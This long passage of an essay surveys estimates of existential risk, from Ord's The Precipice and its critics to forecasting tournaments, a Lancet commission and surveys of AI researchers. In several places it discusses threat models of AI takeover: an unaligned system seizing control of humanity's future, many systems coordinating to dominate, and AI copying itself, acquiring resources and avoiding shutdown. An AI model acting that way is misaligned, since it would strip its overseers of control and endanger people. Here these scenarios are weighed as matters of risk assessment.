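To compare nuclear risk with natural risk, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that 0.1 percent of nuclear wars would cause extinction. With Kennedy's odds of war, the risk of extinction in 1962 would be at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptional year, and the same risk spread over the 81 years since 1945 averages about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is above only the tightest bound.

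The table shows the chance per century that a first nuclear war happens and causes extinction, for different values of the two unknowns.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | 0.1% of wars cause extinction | 1% cause extinction | 10% cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 105 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 16 |

Only the figures in the right-hand column exceed the loosest upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 140 per century, but all except the lowest figure exceed the tightest, 1 in 8,700. The true natural risk is probably well below the loosest bound, since a species with a typical lifespan of a million years has an extinction risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord uses that figure for all natural risks combined and puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000.

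Nuclear weapons have probably put humanity in more danger than it faced for most of its history, and the increase could well be tenfold. An estimate as high as 20 percent per century requires either much more pessimistic assumptions about nuclear war than most of those in the table or a large contribution from other technologies. Humanity has no long record of surviving those technologies, and there is no list of near misses involving them as extensive as the Cold War's.

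## Ord's account of the precipice and his estimate of one in six

Ord's *The Precipice* is the fullest attempt to add the threats from newer technologies to the risk of nuclear war. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six.

### Why the period begins in 1945 and why Ord thinks it must end

Ord dates the precipice from the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, because he thinks human-caused risk then overtook natural risk. He puts natural risk at about one in a million per year, so human-caused risk could exceed it while still being small. But the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have ended the species.

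The best reason for choosing the exact date is the danger of the test. Some of the scientists had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. They thought this unlikely, but according to *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), many feared that their calculations had missed something, and as far as anyone knows nobody told the president. If a well-informed scientist would have put the chance of such a mistake above one in a million, the test was more dangerous than a year of natural hazards. Otherwise, the period would more accurately start in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb. The rest of Ord's argument does not depend on which date is used.

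Ord estimates that the risk rose to about 1 in 100 over the twentieth century, a hundred times the natural level. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, which is about seventeen times the twentieth-century figure.

Ord calls the present level of risk unsustainable because, if it stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving four centuries and about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten. He therefore expects the period to last only a few centuries, and compares it to other limited periods of history, such as the Renaissance and the Enlightenment.

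This conclusion depends on the size of the estimate, as Ord acknowledged to Wiblin and colleagues. If the risk were only 1 percent per century, he said, the case for taking it seriously would still be strong, but the period could go on for a very long time. Humanity would have an even chance of surviving 69 centuries, longer than recorded history. Someone who accepts the 1 percent figure can therefore agree with Ord about what to do now, but has no reason to think the present is a brief and unusual episode.

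### The estimates

Ord lists his estimates for the next hundred years in a table.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
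| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **about 1 in 6** |

Ord counts naturally arising pandemics as anthropogenic because air travel, dense cities and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. He uses "unaligned" AI mainly to mean a system whose goals conflict with human values and which takes control of the future from people.

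If the threats are independent, the rows combine to a total risk of 17.8 percent, close to one in six. AI contributes more than half of that. Without AI the total would be 8.7 percent, and without engineered pandemics as well, 5.6 percent, or about 1 in 18. Nearly all of that 5.6 percent comes from the two vaguest rows, "unforeseen" and "other".

Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised by how high Ord's estimates are for "other" risks and for unforeseen threats. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, and Ord rates it 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war. He rates the unforeseen threats 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

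A row for unforeseen threats is reasonable in principle. Ord notes that people discovered many of the known threats only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that new ones are running out. This supports an estimate above zero but gives little help in choosing between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

Aird also found the AI row ambiguous. An existential catastrophe might come from a system that pursues its own goals, an obedient system that makes a terrible mistake, or one that serves a dictator. Ord concentrates on the first case but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future that AI controls. If the 1 in 10 covers only the first case, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

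Dividing the risk by immediate cause also hides some of the factors that increase it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers effectively adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is at least ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the risk he attributes to great-power war must come through other causes. For example, governments at war might build dangerous pathogens or deploy AI systems they would otherwise have tested for longer.

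### Where the numbers come from

The figures are Ord's own degrees of belief after years of reading and talking to specialists. He warned readers not to take them "to be completely objective" and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. He also said they reflect more than the book's arguments, because he could not fit everything he knew about each risk into a few pages.

Ord's estimates give substantial weight to the possibility that governments would come to take the dangers seriously and that humanity would respond strongly. If, for illustration, there were an even chance of a response that cut the total risk to 5 percent, an overall estimate of one in six would imply a risk of about 28 percent without that response. Comparing Ord's figure with a forecast that assumes business as usual would therefore understate how worried he is.

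For AI, Ord described his reasoning to Wiblin and colleagues as two steps. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that humanity would come through the transition still in charge of its future. The risk is therefore

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

In the book he cites a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But the answers were unstable. When the surveyors asked other researchers about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2138.

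Even certainty about the first step would only double the result, so the second step matters much more. Ord supports it by arguing that humans, unlike orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and cooperate. An AI that surpassed humans in these respects would take away the advantage that put them in control. This is a good reason to worry, but it does not show that the chance of losing control is 20 percent rather than 2 or 60.

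Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. Humanity's long survival suggests that the natural risk is low, and evolution favours pathogens that kill their hosts only when that helps them spread, whereas a weapons designer could try to kill everyone. In 2020 Ord did not think that much of the existential risk came from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it, because the results are not thousands of times worse than the wild strain. He worried more about military programmes, and about small groups that would have fewer resources but might want to destroy humanity.

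### What a probability of one in six means

In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Steven Stern contrasts Ord's estimate with a weather forecast. A forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain is reliable if it rains after about one in six such forecasts. Ord's estimate cannot be checked this way because the next century will happen only once.

Researchers can estimate a few of the risks by counting similar past events. Stern cites Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the history of impacts on the Moon to estimate a 1 in 300 million chance that an extinction-sized asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century. Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in 1 million. The difference may come mostly from assumptions about how large the asteroid would have to be, and Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction. Still, a 300-fold gap for one of the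 best-understood risks is hard to reconcile with Ord's remark that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

Aird doubted that remark too, because he thought uncertainty about orders of magnitude might be appropriate even after years of research. Even a threefold error in every anthropogenic estimate would change the total to about 6 percent if the estimates were too high, or about 47 percent if they were too low.

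Stern distinguishes calibration, which concerns whether the probabilities are correct, from discrimination, which concerns whether they put the threats in the right order. He sees no basis for thinking that Ord's figures are calibrated, and suggests reading them as a ranking. The table would then keep some of its value, since a government choosing between asteroid defence and biosecurity mainly needs to know which risk is larger and roughly by how much.

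But a ranking cannot support Ord's main claim, that humanity is now at a precipice, because that claim requires the numbers to be roughly right. Dividing every figure by 1,000 would leave the order unchanged, but the total would be 1 in 6,000, and at that rate per century humanity would have an even chance of surviving for more than 4,000 centuries. A commenter on Aird's essay suggested a partial test, checking a person's calibration on other questions and hoping that it carries over. That would tell us something about Ord's judgement, but a good record on elections or wars would be weak evidence of good judgement about unprecedented technology.

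Past data can also mislead. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe existing systems rather than the future ones people fear. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects using such forecasts in policy. But governments would still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible.

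### Anchoring and the most alarming row

A vivid number can influence people far more than the evidence behind it justifies. Aird worried that readers would anchor on Ord's table, starting from its figures and adjusting too little. He admitted that merely learning Ord's views had moved his own "quite significantly" towards them. Later estimates close to one in six may be independent confirmation or may simply reflect Ord's influence. Aird proposed that people publish what they would believe if they had never heard anyone else's estimate. Stern suspected that one in six also suits public argument unusually well, because people might ignore 1 in 100 and dismiss 1 in 3 as raving.

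Choosing the largest of many uncertain estimates creates a different problem, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten threats each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and a researcher's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be 1 in 100, which is ten times the true risk.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, modelled this effect with Ord's table as an example, and found that the top threat came out too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. On milder assumptions the median factor was a little over 100. Dividing Ord's 1 in 10 for AI by these factors gives about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1,000. The correction is therefore at least as speculative as the estimate it corrects, and titotal presents the result as very uncertain. The direction of the bias is more secure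 than its size. If Ord's errors are partly random, his figure for AI is more likely to be too high than his figure for asteroids.

### Fodor's lower estimates

Soon after the book came out, the researcher James Fodor argued that Ord had greatly overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. He broke each catastrophe into stages, estimated the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and multiplied these probabilities. He did not want readers to take the results very seriously, but thought they were at least open to inspection, whereas Ord had not explained how he derived his estimates.

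| Engineered pandemic | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Someone produces and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |
| **All five** | **1 in 500,000** |

Ord's estimate is more than 10,000 times as high. Fodor is sceptical, first because a pathogen would have to meet several conditions to cause extinction. He assumes that 7,000 people would be enough for the species to recover, so a pandemic would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999 percent of humanity. The deadliest form of Ebola kills about 90 percent of the people it infects. A pathogen that caused extinction would also have to spread easily, go undetected long enough for travellers to carry it, and work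 in every climate.

Fodor doubts that one organism could combine these properties, because improving one often weakens another. He criticises Ord's account of an experiment in which the virologist Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 bird flu between ferrets until it could spread through the air. None of the six ferrets that caught the resulting strain through the air died during the experiment, and it spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic flu. Ord mentions that the original strain had killed an estimated 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, which might suggest that the new strain was just as deadly.

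Fodor also argues that nobody could be confident that such a weapon would work without testing it on many people in many places, which would be hard to hide. A government that wanted a deterrent would have to prove that it had the pathogen, and could hardly do so without helping its enemies prepare a defence. As biotechnology spreads, more people will be able to cure diseases as well as cause them.

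These are good reasons to think that 1 in 30 is too high for extinction, but the final figure is very sensitive to the five probabilities. If each were three times as high, the result would be about 1 in 2,000. The probabilities for the last two stages may also need to be above 10 percent, because a pathogen that could kill everyone would probably be hard to stop with quarantine and vaccines. Part of the gap arises because Fodor estimates only extinction, while Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse.

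Like Ord, Fodor starts with a 50 percent chance that people develop AI this century that outperforms them at essentially everything. He then assigns a 10 percent chance to each of three further stages: the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. This puts the risk at 1 in 2,000, against Ord's 1 in 10. The two estimates differ only in the chance of existential catastrophe once such an AI exists, which Ord puts at 20 percent and Fodor at 0.1 percent.

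Fodor argues that gaining power takes more than intelligence. Hitler and Stalin rose to power by taking over existing institutions and commanding loyalty, which Fodor thinks would be hard for a machine without a body. He adds that an AI might not single-mindedly maximise anything, and that one that took power might later change its goals.

In reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why an AI could not build relationships through a screen, as most people were doing during the pandemic. Using Fodor's stages, which he read as describing a single dominant AI, Shah got about 1 percent. But he thought it more likely that many systems would coordinate to take power, and for that case he got 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8 percent, close to Ord's figure. His two estimates differ several-fold because they describe the catastrophe differently, and a chain of stages includes only the routes its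 author thought of.

Part of Fodor's case has also become weaker. He doubted that the methods of 2020 could lead to general AI, partly because their successes were in games with a clear score, but language models now do well at many tasks that have no score. His argument about keeping control permanently does not depend on the limits of AI methods, but it is only somewhat reassuring, because a system with values bad enough to subjugate humanity would need some reason to change them for the better.

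Even if Fodor is right about both threats, Ord's total falls only to about 1 in 18, because Fodor did not reassess the "unforeseen" and "other" rows. At that risk per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about twelve centuries. A critic who wants to show that there is no precipice also has to argue that Ord's estimates in those two rows, which he explains least, are too high.

### Thorstad on exaggerated risks

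David Thorstad grants a high level of risk for the sake of argument in *High risk, low reward*, but disputes it directly in a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the risks*. The series covers climate change, then a report on AI systems that seek power, and then biology. In the thirteenth part, Thorstad (2023) searches Ord's chapter on pandemics for arguments that would justify the estimate of 1 in 30, and finds almost none.

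Thorstad accepts most of Ord's facts, including that pathogens escape from laboratories and that biotechnology is becoming cheaper. But a US government assessment of gain-of-function research, about a thousand pages long, included no scenario with more than 80 million deaths, or roughly 1 percent of humanity. Ord describes the Soviet weapons programme, with its 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox, but leaves out an expert's judgement that in twenty years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also denies Ord's claim that the Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted to destroy humanity.

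On natural pandemics, Thorstad objects that nobody thinks 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied that the relevant question is what 10,000 different natural pandemics would do, since some might be far deadlier. Byrnes also pointed out that Ord's estimate extends to the end of the century. A weapons programme in 2085 would have very different tools from the Soviet one, and nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve as well.

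Thorstad thinks Ord needs especially strong arguments for his figure for engineered pandemics because "most experts" are deeply sceptical of it. Several readers disputed that description of expert opinion. One found that Thorstad had cited two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 1 percent for extinction from an engineered pathogen, and the superforecasters 0.01 percent. The experts' median is about a third of Ord's figure, which also includes outcomes other than extinction. But *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* attributes the 1 percent to twelve graduate students, so it is poor evidence of what senior specialists believe.

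Thorstad is right that a neutral reader could not derive 1 in 30 from the arguments in the book. Whether that reader should settle on a much lower number depends on what they believed beforehand. A reader who thinks nearly all imaginable catastrophes are astronomically unlikely will need a detailed case before raising their estimate, but one who is struck by how little anyone knows about the biology of 2085 may think that confidence in a tiny number needs a detailed case too.

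### What Ord thought had changed by 2024

Ord reviewed the four best-known risks in a talk published as *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed.

Most of the existential risk from climate change comes from extreme warming. In 2020 Ord could not rule out a "moist greenhouse", in which extra water vapour might add about 40°C, though he thought it unlikely. By 2024 emissions were well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. John Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* similarly puts the most likely warming on current policies at around 2.7°C, with about a 5 percent chance of 4°C. Ord notes that lower emissions reduced the danger, whereas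 the better estimate of warming showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

Nuclear war had become more likely since Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had withdrawn. Larger arsenals matter to his estimate, which he had kept at 1 in 1,000 partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing weapons to cause extinction.

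Covid-19 had weakened Ord's hope that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. The unity lasted only a few months, and afterwards governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. On the other hand, several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two years. Ord was also excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal an unknown pathogen, and about cleaning indoor air. Both would work against engineered diseases and require little effort from the public. But he feared that language models would help more people make biological weapons.

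The AI systems that worried Ord in 2020 learned by playing games to win and knew nothing of human values, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Ord thought this had changed the problem from telling AI about ethics to making it care about ethics. He was also somewhat reassured that the models were not inherently agents, and he thought their abilities might level off near the human level of the text they learned from. Both reasons for reassurance have since weakened, because companies now build agents out of language models and the best systems have surpassed leading human experts in some fields. In 2024 Ord was already alarmed that a race between a few laboratories had become one between the world's largest companies, though he was encouraged by how quickly governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

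Ord gave no new probabilities in the talk. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. Even if the risk of nuclear war doubled, his rounded figure would still be 1 in 1,000.

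## What surveys and forecasting tournaments say about this century

Ord's table records one person's judgement, so nothing in it offsets his errors. Combining many people's estimates can cancel out errors, but only if the people don't all make the same ones. That is hard to ensure for existential risk, because the people willing to estimate it have often read one another's work.

### Estimates from 2003 and 2008

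Rees thought in 2003 that civilisation had no better than a 50 percent chance of surviving until 2100. Lists of existential risk estimates often include this figure, but Rees was writing about the collapse of present civilisation, from which survivors might recover. His figure is therefore compatible with a much lower existential risk.

Five years later, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. For single causes, the medians included 5 percent for superintelligent AI, 5 percent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic and 1 percent for nuclear war.

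People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than people who don't. Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the results, although some participants may have meant a blank as a zero. The estimate for nanotechnology now looks the most dated. Participants rated it as dangerous as AI, but in 2020 Ord did not give it a separate row in his table. That change probably has more to do with what researchers were discussing than with any discovery that nanotechnology weapons were impossible.

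### How the 2022 tournament worked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the word "superforecaster" through his research, funded by American intelligence agencies, which found that a small group of volunteer forecasters was consistently more accurate than the rest. Existential risk is a much harder subject for forecasting tournaments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that short-range events that could stand in for the long-range ones are hard to find.

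The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and had 59 questions, on subjects from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage they read the arguments of other teams. Clancy (2023) calls the results a "gold standard" in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* and notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

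The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer, but not on questions about 2100. For long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came. The organisers hoped that people who understood everyone else's reasoning would also have weighed the evidence well. They gave prizes for persuasive written arguments too.

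Reciprocal scoring, though, rewards participants for predicting what others think, so if everyone overrates a danger, whoever predicts the overrating will score best. The participants who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk, but this is less reason to trust those estimates than it seems. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

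### What the forecasters expected

The table breaks down by cause the tournament's overall medians for extinction by 2100. The expert column gives the median forecast of specialists in each cause. The institute asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
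|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' median estimates for the three causes add up to less than half of their median for the total. Medians need not add up, because the person with the median estimate for AI may be far from the median on nuclear war, and because many people round a small total to 1 percent. Individual estimates also varied widely. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

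The two groups were much closer on catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The experts' median was 20 percent, about twice the superforecasters' 9 percent, whereas their median for extinction was six times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters expected one catastrophe in nine to end in extinction and experts expected three in ten. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe could kill everyone.

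The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and sceptics argued that even this was extremely hard to bring about. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Others doubted that an AI system would hunt down isolated tribes that posed no threat to it. These are good arguments against extinction, but they do little to rule out an existential catastrophe. If an AI system took permanent control of the world and left only isolated tribes totalling more than 5,000 people alone, forecasts of no extinction would be correct even though humanity had lost nearly all of its potential.

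The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4 percent against 2.1 percent), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. More strangely, they considered nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord rates engineered pandemics as 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. In most research on nuclear winter, a great many people survive, so it is hard to see why a war would be more likely than a pathogen to reduce humanity to 5,000 people.

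### Why months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters changed each other's views little, despite four months of discussion and money for good arguments. The two groups did not converge on good predictions, though Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have let them.

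This would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between the short-range and long-range forecasts fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that worried people expect the next few years to look ordinary and the danger to come later.

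The tournament's format hindered discussion. In the replies to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants described teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, with hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a response. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Some answers were also careless. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

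The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common topic, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised on the EA Forum with *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The gap between the groups may partly reflect differences between people inside and outside the movement. This doesn't show which side was right, since people may join the movement because they have looked closely at the risks.

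In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

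The sceptics and the worried group gave much closer forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently doubted that advanced AI would be safe, but thought it would be slow to arrive or slow to do its damage.

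A survey after the original tournament supports the same conclusion. When superforecasters assumed that by 2070 there would be AI that could replace human labour cheaply, or change the world as profoundly, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 percent, so the experts' median was about twice the superforecasters', compared with nine times in the initial forecasts. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratios mean little, but timing clearly accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

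### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. The most surprising results were in AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding long texts.

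| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not four independent errors.

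Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, but the experts made larger errors about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have predicted AI progress better because they expected technology in general to change faster, not because they understood AI especially well.

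Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though still no better than continuing the trend. Neither rule would help predict extinction. Always predicting no change, for example, would give the correct answer every year until humanity went extinct.

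The institute had hoped that participants' short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100, so the results do not show which side's extinction forecasts are more reliable.

The errors about AI still matter because the superforecasters' low risk estimates depended partly on expecting slow progress. They gave only a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while the experts gave 9 percent. Someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain by 2070, but otherwise shares the superforecasters' views, should put the risk at about 1 percent, the figure the superforecasters gave on that assumption. That is several times their original estimate, but still well below the experts' estimate before they saw any of these results.

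### The Lancet Commission

The tournament's odds reached a much larger audience in October 2026, when a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published its report on global threats to health in the twenty-first century. The commission identified 17 threats and described two as having "extinction potential": malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 include obesity, smoking, air pollution, climate change and naturally occurring pandemics.

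This odd mixture results from how the Commission defines threats. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, they are the largest causes of future health loss that policy could reduce. The Commission measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it estimated the difference in DALYs between a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100. The difference was largest for obesity, at 23.1 billion.

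As Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to strike this century. It left out mirror life because nobody has made any yet and its dangers are too uncertain to quantify. The second decision is harder to defend, because a danger that nobody can quantify may still be large, and the AI systems that might cause extinction don't exist yet either.

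The Commission had no historical record from which to calculate the odds of extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the Commission's figures to the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 0.4 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and AI specialists gave 3 percent. Their appearance in *The Lancet* shows that the Commission found them credible, but it is not new evidence that they are correct. The figures also fit the Commission's threat imperfectly, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, including without deliberate misuse.

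Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) is an example of how news media report such a finding. The headline is accurate, but it omits the probability and would be equally accurate whether that was 0.4 percent or 40 percent.

The choice of unit also matters here. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4 percent gives about 1.3 billion, and multiplying it by the experts' 3 percent gives 9.6 billion. Both are far below the figure for obesity. The Commission sensibly put the two extinction threats in a separate tier, because a count of years lost up to 2100 leaves out everyone who would have lived later, a loss Schell called the second death.

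### What AI researchers say

Some AI researchers now give far higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Anderson points out that this is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. Spread evenly, their 3 percent comes to about 0.4 percent per decade, so Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade is more than 25 times theirs. These estimates are too far apart for both to be roughly right.

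Hubinger has seen four more years of progress than the tournament's experts had, and he works with some of the most advanced systems. But people who work on preventing a danger usually chose that work because they already took the danger seriously, so his estimate is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Other well-known estimates are even harder to compare. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk has given a 20 percent chance of "annihilation". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such estimates can refer to extinction, existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control. Amodei's phrase could cover a lasting dictatorship, which Hubinger's would not.

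A survey of the whole profession should avoid some of these problems. In late 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Different respondents saw different versions of the question, one of which asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

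The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Five people who answered 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would produce almost the same median and mean. The median represents the typical researcher better, but it would stay at 5 percent even if the two most worried people in this example raised their answers to 100 percent.

Another version of the question covered only the next 100 years, and the mean was 14.4 percent. Respondents may have thought nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

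Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that said, in various forms, that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers hadn't quite said that, because the survey question also covered a future in which people survive but are disempowered.

Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent and a median in the band from 40 to 60 percent. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but the largest difference was probably that these people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in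 existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

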